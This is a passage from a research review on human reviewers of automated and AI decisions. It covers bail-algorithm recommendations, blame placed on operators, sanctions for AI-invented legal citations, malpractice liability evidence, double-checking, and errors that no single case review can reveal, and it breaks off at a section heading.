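Doctors sometimes follow AI when they should not. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even physicians with training in AI literacy followed bad advice. But these results don't show that liability is the cause, because a doctor who trusts the AI would behave the same way as one who is afraid to contradict it.

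Court records are not much help yet. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, where researchers can't see them. Planted test cases could help answer the question if researchers also varied how much personal liability the radiologists faced.

### Judges and the cover of a recommendation

The best field evidence comes from bail hearings. After an arrest, an American judge may release the defendant until trial or demand money bail, which keeps those who can't pay in jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) explains that only lenient mistakes are visible, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but can't see whether a jailed one would have behaved well.

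Kentucky scored defendants on a checklist, and court officers could tell judges whether someone's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges were lenient in only 32% of cases. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

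*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants who got a new recommendation with high-risk defendants who did not. Lenient decisions rose by roughly half for the low- and moderate-risk group. The scoring had not changed, so if judges used the system only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference to those who already knew the risk level.

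Some of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors and whose low risk was obvious without a score.

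Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Departing from a risk assessment can expose an official to blame. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail did not match the assessment.

This explanation fits the data, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason. Whatever the cause, judges who followed the recommendation decided less defensively, because the legislature had designed it to counter their habit of jailing people to be safe.

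Fear of blame seems to make judges agree with an algorithm more often when it recommends the choice they are less likely to be blamed for. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, those seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra agreement hardly changed the rate at which defendants broke their bail conditions or committed new crimes. This is the most direct evidence that public pressure makes decision-makers agree with a system. However, the pressure came from voters rather than courts, and the judges may have wanted to look tough on crime whatever the algorithm recommended.

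Agreeing with the system can be a good result. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges in one court system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A little more fear of overriding might have improved their decisions. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have. Blame for overriding would discourage both groups, so it would also prevent some overrides that improve decisions.

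### How observers judge the person at the controls

Reviewers also answer to managers, who may misjudge how much the reviewer contributed. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University measure a person's contribution with a formula from information theory:

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's output. The person's responsibility is 0 if she always follows the system and 1 if she ignores it. Suppose a system flags half of all items, and an inspector rejects 90% of the flagged ones and 10% of the others. Before we see the flags, her choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the flags reduces this to 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 47%.

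In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) put 60 engineering students in pairs. One student sorted factory items into intact and defective with the help of an alert system, while the other watched. Each pair used an accurate system and a weaker one that was only as good as the student working alone. With the accurate system, an ideal inspector would have had a responsibility of 12%, because she would nearly always have followed it, but the students had a responsibility of 49%. They intervened far too much when the system was good, even though they faced no threat of blame.

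With the accurate system, the students who did the sorting rated their own responsibility at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while those who watched rated the sorters' responsibility at 3.1. With the weaker system, the observers' ratings were slightly lower than the sorters' own, so the observers adjusted too little for the quality of the system. A manager with the same habit might blame a reviewer who had sensibly trusted a good system, which would give the reviewer a reason to override it more often. Jurors' attitudes towards doctors give doctors a reason to override less often.

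The evidence that observers overrate people's responsibility for bad outcomes is weaker than the evidence for their failure to adjust. Douer and Meyer predicted this overrating but found it only with the weaker system, and only when observers saw that system first. They also report that managers in a factory control room held operators more responsible for failures than the formula justified. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents that study as a proof of concept.

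### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this kind of misjudgement can serve to protect the technology. The nearest human takes the blame, although she had little control over the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and their press coverage. In an often-cited example, prosecutors charged the safety driver, and not the company, after an Uber test car crashed in 2018. Cases like these show that people can be blamed this way, but not how often it happens.

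Experiments support the idea that people blame a human who could hardly have prevented the harm. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that drove itself for a long time, suddenly prompted the driver to take over, and then crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They understood that a driver whose mind had wandered was less able to react, but they did not blame that driver less or the manufacturer more.

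The second half of Elish's idea, that the human's presence protects others, has less support. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other parties involved with the AI less responsible when a person supervised it. This is what Elish's idea predicts, but the participants were giving opinions, not deciding a real claim.

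Other results don't fit so well. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found in three studies with 628 people that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. But the humans and machines in these studies acted independently, whereas a reviewer's main job is to catch the machine's mistakes. People may therefore think a reviewer has broken a norm whenever she misses one.

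A radiologist who misses a bleed is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because she could see the scan and had the power to report the bleed. A better example would be a radiologist who had thirty seconds per scan, or a benefits caseworker blamed for a threshold she had never seen. None of the mock-juror studies varied how much time or information the doctor had, so we don't know whether jurors would blame a doctor less for having too little of either.

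The related term "liability sponge" usually means a person an organisation keeps in a process so that she will bear legal responsibility. Using the term makes a claim about the organisation's motives as well as about who gets the blame, so it needs more evidence than a claim about blame alone. Beckers and colleagues mention a practice that fits, in which makers of partially automated cars put liability on drivers through terms of use that require them to be ready to take over at any moment.

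An employed reviewer would make a poor liability sponge for damages, because her employer usually has to pay for her negligence. She can still take the blame in other ways, such as through a disciplinary hearing or a dismissal that lets the organisation tell the public it has dealt with the problem. A self-employed doctor can absorb damages too, at least up to the limit of her insurance.

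## Have signatures, licences and sanctions reduced errors in the professions that use them?

There is little evidence that signatures, licences and sanctions have reduced errors. American courts have fined and suspended lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, but nobody knows how many more invented cases lawyers would cite without these sanctions. The research on doctors is stronger, and mostly finds that patients do no better where doctors are more likely to be sued.

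### Lawyers and invented citations

If sign-off by a licensed person prevents errors anywhere, it should do so when lawyers use AI to draft court filings. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft is under more personal pressure than most reviewers. She signs the filing, which in an American federal court makes her responsible for what it says. A judge can fine her, and her licensing body can suspend her. Checking is also easy, because she can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists.

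The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case made news worldwide, so most lawyers probably heard about the danger soon afterwards.

Invented citations kept appearing anyway. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In late December 2025 it held 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 for 4 June 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, gives 2,184 by 10 October.

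Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 concerned people who represented themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026. The pattern in the UK is similar. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64 of his 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear.

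Lee, a barrister, warns that his figures can't establish whether lawyers or non-lawyers make more errors. To conclude that a licence makes lawyers more careful, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. Some of Lee's entries are also only suspected cases of AI use.

### What courts punish

Most of the penalties are small. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Some of these sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The database records a professional sanction in 116 entries, about one in five. Many of the others ended with a warning or an order to explain.

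A lawyer's incentive to check carefully depends on the average penalty for a missed error. If about one lawyer in four pays, and the typical payment is $3,000, the expected payment is around $800 for a lawyer whose invented citation reaches the database. It is lower for invented citations in general, because some go unnoticed. A few very large awards raise the average, and the public embarrassment is probably worse for many lawyers than the fine.

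The courts' reasons for larger or smaller penalties often concern what the lawyer did after the error came to light:

| Case | Penalty | What the lawyers did about the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | Made false and misleading statements to the court |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served | Found the error before the hearing, didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern |
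| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 | Was slow to accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court | Filed a correction that didn't disclose the use of AI |

In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the courts wrote that more candour would or might have led to lesser sanctions. Lawyers who read these decisions learn to admit an error quickly after making it. This helps the court and the other side, but it gives lawyers little extra reason to look up every case before they sign.

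Even being caught doesn't always make lawyers check properly. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. They knew that a judge and an opponent would read the new brief with suspicion, which is about as much accountability as a reviewer can have. This example shows that strong pressure sometimes fails, but it can't show how lawyers usually respond.

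Judges have tried other sanctions. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports a milder order by a federal judge in Maine, who required a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm. Those procedures could also prevent errors by the lawyer's colleagues, which a fine does only indirectly.

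### A firm with training, a policy and a second review

Perhaps the most instructive case involves Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case about the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026).

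Sullivan & Cromwell already had most of the safeguards that a regulator might ask for. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes partner Andrew Dietderich's apology to the judge, in which he says that the firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools and tracked who had done so. The firm also instructed them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". The lawyers did not follow the policy in this case, and the firm's separate citation review also missed the errors.

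Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented the Prince Group, found the AI hallucinations in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. They had not written the motion, had no reason to trust it, and stood to gain if it was wrong. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more hallucinations, but did find other mistakes. Above the Law counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, some of them for ordinary human errors in citation style.

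The apology doesn't explain why the citation review failed. Above the Law suspects that people edit less thoroughly when they start from a text an AI tool has written, which would be a form of automation bias. This is a guess, and the emergency may have mattered as much. We also can't judge from this case how often the firm's safeguards work, because nobody outside the firm knows how many invented citations its reviewers have removed from other filings.

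### What a rising count can't show

The number of decisions in Charlotin's database depends on three things:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Only the middle term measures how careful lawyers are. Suppose that it halves while the other two rise:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
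| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 10% | 30% |
| Decisions in the database | 20 | 300 |

The count rises fifteenfold even though lawyers have become twice as careful. These numbers are invented, but the first and third terms very probably have risen. Many more lawyers use AI than in 2023. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and have better tools for finding it, including an automated reference checker that Charlotin built. Opposing lawyers sometimes also have money at stake. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use.

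The database has also grown more steadily in recent months than its totals suggest, by about 5.3 decisions a day between late December 2025 and early June 2026 and about 5.0 a day from then until 10 October. If the use of AI in filings grew over those months, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen. It is equally possible that courts caught a smaller share of the invented citations, or that Charlotin could not add decisions any faster.

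A fall in the share would not prove that sanctions caused it, because AI tools may also have improved. Lee writes that he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but the tools have not improved that much. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools built for legal research gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, though newer tools may do better.

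The economic model of checking predicts that a lawyer will check a great deal at error rates like those, so a lawyer who skips the check has probably overrated her tool. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), counsel had used a research product from an established legal publisher, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. A larger fine has little effect on a lawyer who believes her tool doesn't make mistakes.

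### The data that would settle it

Researchers would need a random sample of court filings, not just those that drew complaints. Software could check whether each cited case exists, and a person could confirm the apparent fakes. Including filings from before 2023 would show how often lawyers cited nonexistent cases through ordinary carelessness. An anonymous survey could estimate how many filings involved AI.

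If 1% of filings contain an invented citation, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from before a change and 4,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. Checking that many filings would once have taken years of work, but automated checkers make it feasible.

A test of whether sign-off reduces errors would also need a comparison group. According to UNC Law Library, one American state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certificate about AI use and decided against it. If invented citations became rarer in courts that adopted such a rule, but not in similar courts without one, this would be good evidence that the added sign-off works.

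The effect of fines is harder to isolate because judges tend to fine the worst offenders. A lawyer who pays $10,000 and then offends again may have been more careless from the start than one who got a warning. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much stricter than others, so researchers could compare the later filings of lawyers assigned to strict judges with those of lawyers assigned to lenient ones.

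### Doctors who face more or less liability

Nobody has done this for lawyers, but economists have studied for decades whether the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful. American states differ in how easily patients can sue and how much they can win, and many have changed their rules. If the threat works, patients should do better where it is greater.

Signatures, licences and sanctions mostly haven't reduced errors in the professions that use them. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 American studies published since 1990. The studies measured the threat of liability by factors such as the number of successful claims, the price of malpractice insurance and the presence of laws that limit damages.

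| What the studies measured | Studies | No sign that liability improves care | Some sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The last column makes the evidence for liability look stronger than it is, because many of these studies included dozens of statistical tests, and only a few of the tests showed an effect. For example, Dhankhar and Khan (2009) ran 56 tests on births. Three were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce, and one of those three linked more lawsuits to worse outcomes.

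The strongest evidence that the threat of liability does protect patients comes from Zabinski and Black (2018), who studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering. A cap reduces the threat to doctors, so if the threat had been keeping patients safe, complications should have risen afterwards. They rose in 62 of 93 tests of non-fatal complications, and injuries to mothers during vaginal births rose by about 7%. Mello and colleagues found no obvious flaw in the study, but note that with only five states, another change at the same time could have distorted the result.

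Several studies looked at aspects of care that patients or inspectors can see, which may respond to pressure differently from errors. Carlson and colleagues (2019) found that after a patient filed a claim against an emergency doctor, the doctor's ratings from patients rose by about 6.5 percentile points. This change in behaviour may be welcome, but patient ratings do not measure errors such as missed heart attacks. Entman and colleagues (1994) examined obstetricians' records, including the quality of their documentation and testing, and found that doctors with a history of claims did not provide better care or have fewer adverse events than other doctors.

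### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not work

Mello and colleagues suggest several reasons why liability has so little effect. Most patients injured by negligence never bring a claim, while many with weak cases do, so doctors see lawsuits as bad luck rather than a judgement on their work. Insurance usually pays the damages, and a doctor's premiums don't normally rise after a claim. Many doctors are also unsure what the law requires of them in a given situation. Finally, some errors are momentary lapses, such as misreading a label at four in the morning. A larger penalty can't deter these because the doctor did not choose to be careless.

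Some of the review's limits could hide a real benefit. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), a commentary published with the review, points out that careless doctors attract more lawsuits. A study could therefore find worse care among doctors who are sued more often, even if each lawsuit made them more careful. Of the 37 studies, 21 have this problem because their measures of liability included claims or insurance costs. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid it, but doctors often don't know their state's law or notice when it changes, so the changes may not have affected how threatened they felt.

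Sage and Underhill worry that more liability could weaken the motives that already make doctors careful, such as concern for patients and pride in their work. Like Mello and colleagues, they would rather make the hospital liable, because it can change how a whole department works.

The standard of care the law requires may matter more than how much doctors have to pay for falling short of it. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found evidence suggesting that care may improve when a state redefines negligence to require a higher standard. They found no deterioration in care after states capped damages. Doctors can learn what to do differently from a higher standard, while a higher penalty only gives them another reason to do what they were already trying to do.

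### Patients who could not sue

Nearly all the studies in the review compare doctors who face more liability with doctors who face less. Only one, Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019), compares liability with no liability. It used a rule that prevented active-duty members of the US armed forces from suing over their care in military hospitals. Their families could sue over care in the same hospitals, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital.

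Soldiers are younger and fitter than many of their relatives, so simply comparing the two groups would be unfair. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at what happened when the military closed a hospital and its patients had to go elsewhere. A soldier who moved to a civilian hospital gained the right to sue, while a soldier's spouse already had it.

Suppose a soldier's stay costs $9,500 in the military hospital and a relative's costs $10,000, and both cost $12,000 in the civilian hospital. Moving to the civilian hospital adds $2,000 to the cost of the relative's care, which reflects the change of hospital, and $2,500 to the cost of the soldier's. The extra $500 is an estimate of what doctors spend because the soldier can now sue.

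Removing patients' right to sue reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%. The researchers explain in the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* that much of this saving appears to come from fewer diagnostic tests. According to Mello and colleagues, the study found no sign that liability reduced deaths within 90 days or a year, readmissions within 30 days, or complications for mothers and babies. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have led doctors to provide more care without making patients safer.

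Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending suggestive, and other research on defensive medicine is mixed. The review *Defensive healthcare practice* cites an earlier review in which laws limiting lawsuits were associated with lower health spending in about half of the studies and had no significant effect in the others. The finding on outcomes also calls for caution, because a study can miss a small rise in a rare kind of harm.

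The study is also limited as evidence about personal liability, because military doctors are federal employees. Even when a soldier's relative sued successfully, the government paid the damages, not the doctor. Within military hospitals, the study therefore measures the effect of a possible lawsuit, with its paperwork and stress, rather than the effect of having to pay. Military doctors also had licences and superiors whether or not their patients could sue, so the study doesn't show what would happen if nobody held them to account.

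### What carries over to automated decisions

Several reasons why lawsuits fail to improve medicine probably also apply to reviewers of automated outputs. Penalties are only weakly related to errors, since many people who wrongly lose a benefit or a loan never complain. An employer or insurer usually pays instead of the reviewer. A reviewer's attention can also lapse for a moment, particularly after hundreds of correct outputs.

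Defensive medical tests probably have a counterpart in the review of automated decisions. A caseworker who wants to protect herself can ask every claimant for another bank statement. This makes her file look more thorough, but it can improve her decision only if the statement shows something she didn't already know, and the claimant waits longer.

Other features of medicine apply less readily to the review of automated decisions. A doctor usually examines the patient and forms her own opinion, while a reviewer often starts from the system's answer. The system also records what it recommended and what the reviewer did, so a reviewer's errors may be easier to trace than a doctor's. This could make penalties match actual errors more closely, but it could also expose the reviewer to unfair blame, as when mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged.

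The doctors and lawyers in this research also had a professional licence to protect. Slightly more liability may have no effect on a doctor who already worries about it, but expecting to be questioned for the first time might have a large effect on a caseworker. Her situation is closer to that of the students in the experiments, who made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable. The medical evidence is most relevant to proposals to increase penalties for people who already face them.

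Unlike most reviewers, lawyers have an opponent with the time and motive to check their work. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment on a doctor's signature often has nobody to check the doctor's decision. Evidence from court filings may therefore understate how well sign-off works, because opponents expose errors that would stay hidden in other fields, but it may also overstate it, because lawyers know that an opponent will read what they sign.

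### A second check and a second signature

An organisation that doesn't trust one reviewer often adds another. The benefit depends on whether the second person repeats the check or only approves the first person's result.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If they work independently, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer simply trusts the first and signs, 20% still get through despite the second signature.

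Two reviewers usually miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easy errors and 35% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Each reviewer misses 20% overall, and both miss the same error about 6% of the time, even though neither sees the other's work. The benefit of a second reviewer can also disappear if each relaxes because she expects the other to catch mistakes. If each starts to miss 45% of errors, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

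A recent court case shows that a second person can sign a document without checking it. American lawyers who appear in a court away from home often need a local lawyer to join them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That was probably fair, since the local lawyer had little time to check anything. But a reader of the brief might reasonably have assumed that all three lawyers had independently checked its citations.

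When a hospital asks two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, the second nurse can read the prescription and work out the dose before she hears her colleague's answer, or she can hear the answer, agree and sign. Both methods leave two signatures on the chart, so a count of completed double-checks measures only how often both nurses signed. To find out whether the second nurse prevents errors, an observer would have to compare the medicine in the syringe with the prescription.

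An audit partner leads the team that examines a company's accounts, and she has to approve its report even if only the firm's name appears on it. Requiring her to sign in her own name therefore adds no extra check, though it might make her question the team harder. The firm might then spend more hours on the audit and keep fuller records, but investors would benefit only if she approved fewer false accounts.

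For automated decisions, an independent check means the second reviewer sees the evidence before the system's output or her colleague's decision. She also needs a different source of information, because two lawyers who ask the same AI tool whether a case exists may get the same wrong answer. The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, but their checks are only partly independent because both start from the match the system proposed.

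An independent check takes as much time as the first review, so an organisation could check only a random sample of cases and record how often the two reviewers disagree. If second reviewers disagree with the first in 8% of cases when they cannot see the first decision, but in only 1% when they can, the ordinary process of showing them the decision misses about seven of every eight disagreements that independent review would reveal.

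## Which errors cannot be seen by checking one case at a time?

A reviewer who judges all her cases correctly will still miss errors in cases she never sees, changes too small to notice in one person's caseload, and faults in a rule that everybody has applied correctly. A larger penalty doesn't help her catch these, because reading the same files more carefully won't reveal them. But a single reviewer can sometimes find a fault in the system if she has information the system lacks or meets a case that makes the fault obvious.

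### Cases that nobody shows her

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1,000 of the claims are fraudulent. A system flags 2,000 claims, including 600 of the fraudulent ones. The reviewer refuses those 600 and approves the other 1,400, so she scores 100% in any audit of her decisions. The remaining 400 fraudulent claims are paid without review.

Now suppose a manager raises the threshold, so the system flags only 1,000 claims and catches 450 frauds. The reviewer still scores 100%, although 550 frauds now get through. To her, the system even seems to have improved, because 45% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, up from 30%.

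To find the missed frauds, somebody has to check claims that the system did not flag. At the original threshold there are 98,000 of these, and about one in 245 is fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about four frauds, which is consistent with anything from about 110 to 1,000 missed frauds in total. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 41 and narrow the range to between 290 and 545.

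*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI models that judge the output of medical AI systems, recommends that auditors review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing the judge's verdict. It also recommends that organisations state which changes their monitoring can detect, and how quickly. Sending only the uncertain or high-risk cases to a clinician is cheaper, but it works only if the AI judge correctly identifies those cases.

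A stricter threshold also makes the errors left in a reviewer's queue harder to spot, because it removes the easy ones and leaves the faces that look most alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of similar faces, most of which commercial face-recognition software would wrongly match at some threshold. The volunteers accepted about 9% of the false matches that pass only a loose threshold, but 21% of those that also pass a much stricter one.

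The strict setting is still safer overall. Out of a million comparisons between different people, the software wrongly matches 1,000 at the loose setting and 10 at the strict one. At the volunteers' error rates, a reviewer would miss roughly 90 of the 1,000 and about two of the 10. But the share of false matches she catches would fall from 91% to 79%, and a manager who looked only at that figure might reprimand her for a drop caused by the setting he chose. The rate at which volunteers accepted false matches also varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate.

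### Patterns too faint for one caseload

Suppose a faulty update raises the system's error rate for one group of claimants from 2% to 4%. A reviewer who handles 50 of their claims a month can now expect two errors instead of one.

| | One reviewer | Forty reviewers together |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from the group each month | 50 | 2,000 |
| Expected errors before the update | 1 | 40 |
| Expected errors after the update | 2 | 80 |
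| Chance of at least that many errors if nothing had changed | 26% | Less than 1 in 10 million |

She could therefore conclude almost nothing from two errors in a month. In 40% of the months after the update, she would see only one error or none. She would need about nine months of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Forty reviewers who pooled their records could detect it within a month.

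If each reviewer complained whenever she saw two or more errors in a month, about 11 of the 40 would complain in an ordinary month and about 24 after the update. A manager who considered each complaint separately could reasonably attribute it to chance, but if he counted the complaints, he would soon notice that something had changed.

These figures hold only if reviewers hear about every error, and they usually don't. If they hear about only a quarter of the errors, the forty reviewers together would see known errors rise from 10 a month to 20, a count that chance alone would produce about once in 300 months. The single reviewer would see no known errors in most months.

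People also seem to find a pattern more easily when they see all the data at once. The University Record's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes several studies in which students examined an invented company that discriminated against women in all ten of its departments. Students who saw the pay and performance data in one large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination than those who saw one department at a time, although both groups eventually saw the data for every department. A reviewer working through a queue is in a similar position to the second group, but with weeks between cases rather than minutes.

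### A wrong rule, correctly applied

A reviewer normally checks whether an output fits the file. If the system measures the wrong thing, the output can fit every file perfectly.

American health systems used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicted what each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one hospital that automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

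A doctor who checked one of these referrals would have found a score that matched the patient's past bills. The researchers found the bias by comparing about 6,000 Black patients with 43,500 white ones. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. One doctor would struggle to notice an average difference of one illness among the few patients she saw with similar scores, and the system never referred patients below the 55th percentile to her.

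The file may not record which rule produced the result. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds. A reviewer who compares a file from spring with one from autumn may therefore be unable to tell that the system changed in between.

### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

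A fault that develops while people are using the system should be easier to notice, because they can compare it with how the system worked before. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 physicians, more than a third of whom were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten. As an extra clue, the sound and the picture in the last ten came from different recordings.

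The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had got worse. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the physicians had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them. It did not improve accuracy overall, and on the last ten recordings this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The group's first answers had been right more than 52% of the time, so some physicians changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. They also became less confident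 in their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI.

Each group had only 24 people, so a larger study might not find the gap of about 13 points again. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that forming a view first helps people resist a failing system. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, so reading the scan first could help a doctor in court even if it doesn't make her patients safer.

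The physicians' own mistakes probably made the AI's decline harder to see. A physician notices a possible AI error only when she disagrees with the AI, and sometimes she is the one who is wrong. Suppose that she is right 75% of the time on her own, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's:

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Times she would disagree with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
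| 60% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 7.5 |

The AI makes four times as many errors in the second block as in the first, but she disagrees with it only one and a half times as often. She could easily attribute the extra disagreements to a few difficult recordings.

The experiment has other limits. Real systems rarely fail as fast as this one did, and a real physician could also examine the patient. The researchers did not vary how accountable the physicians were, so we don't know whether a physician who feared a lawsuit would have noticed the failure sooner.

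### When the outcomes are visible too

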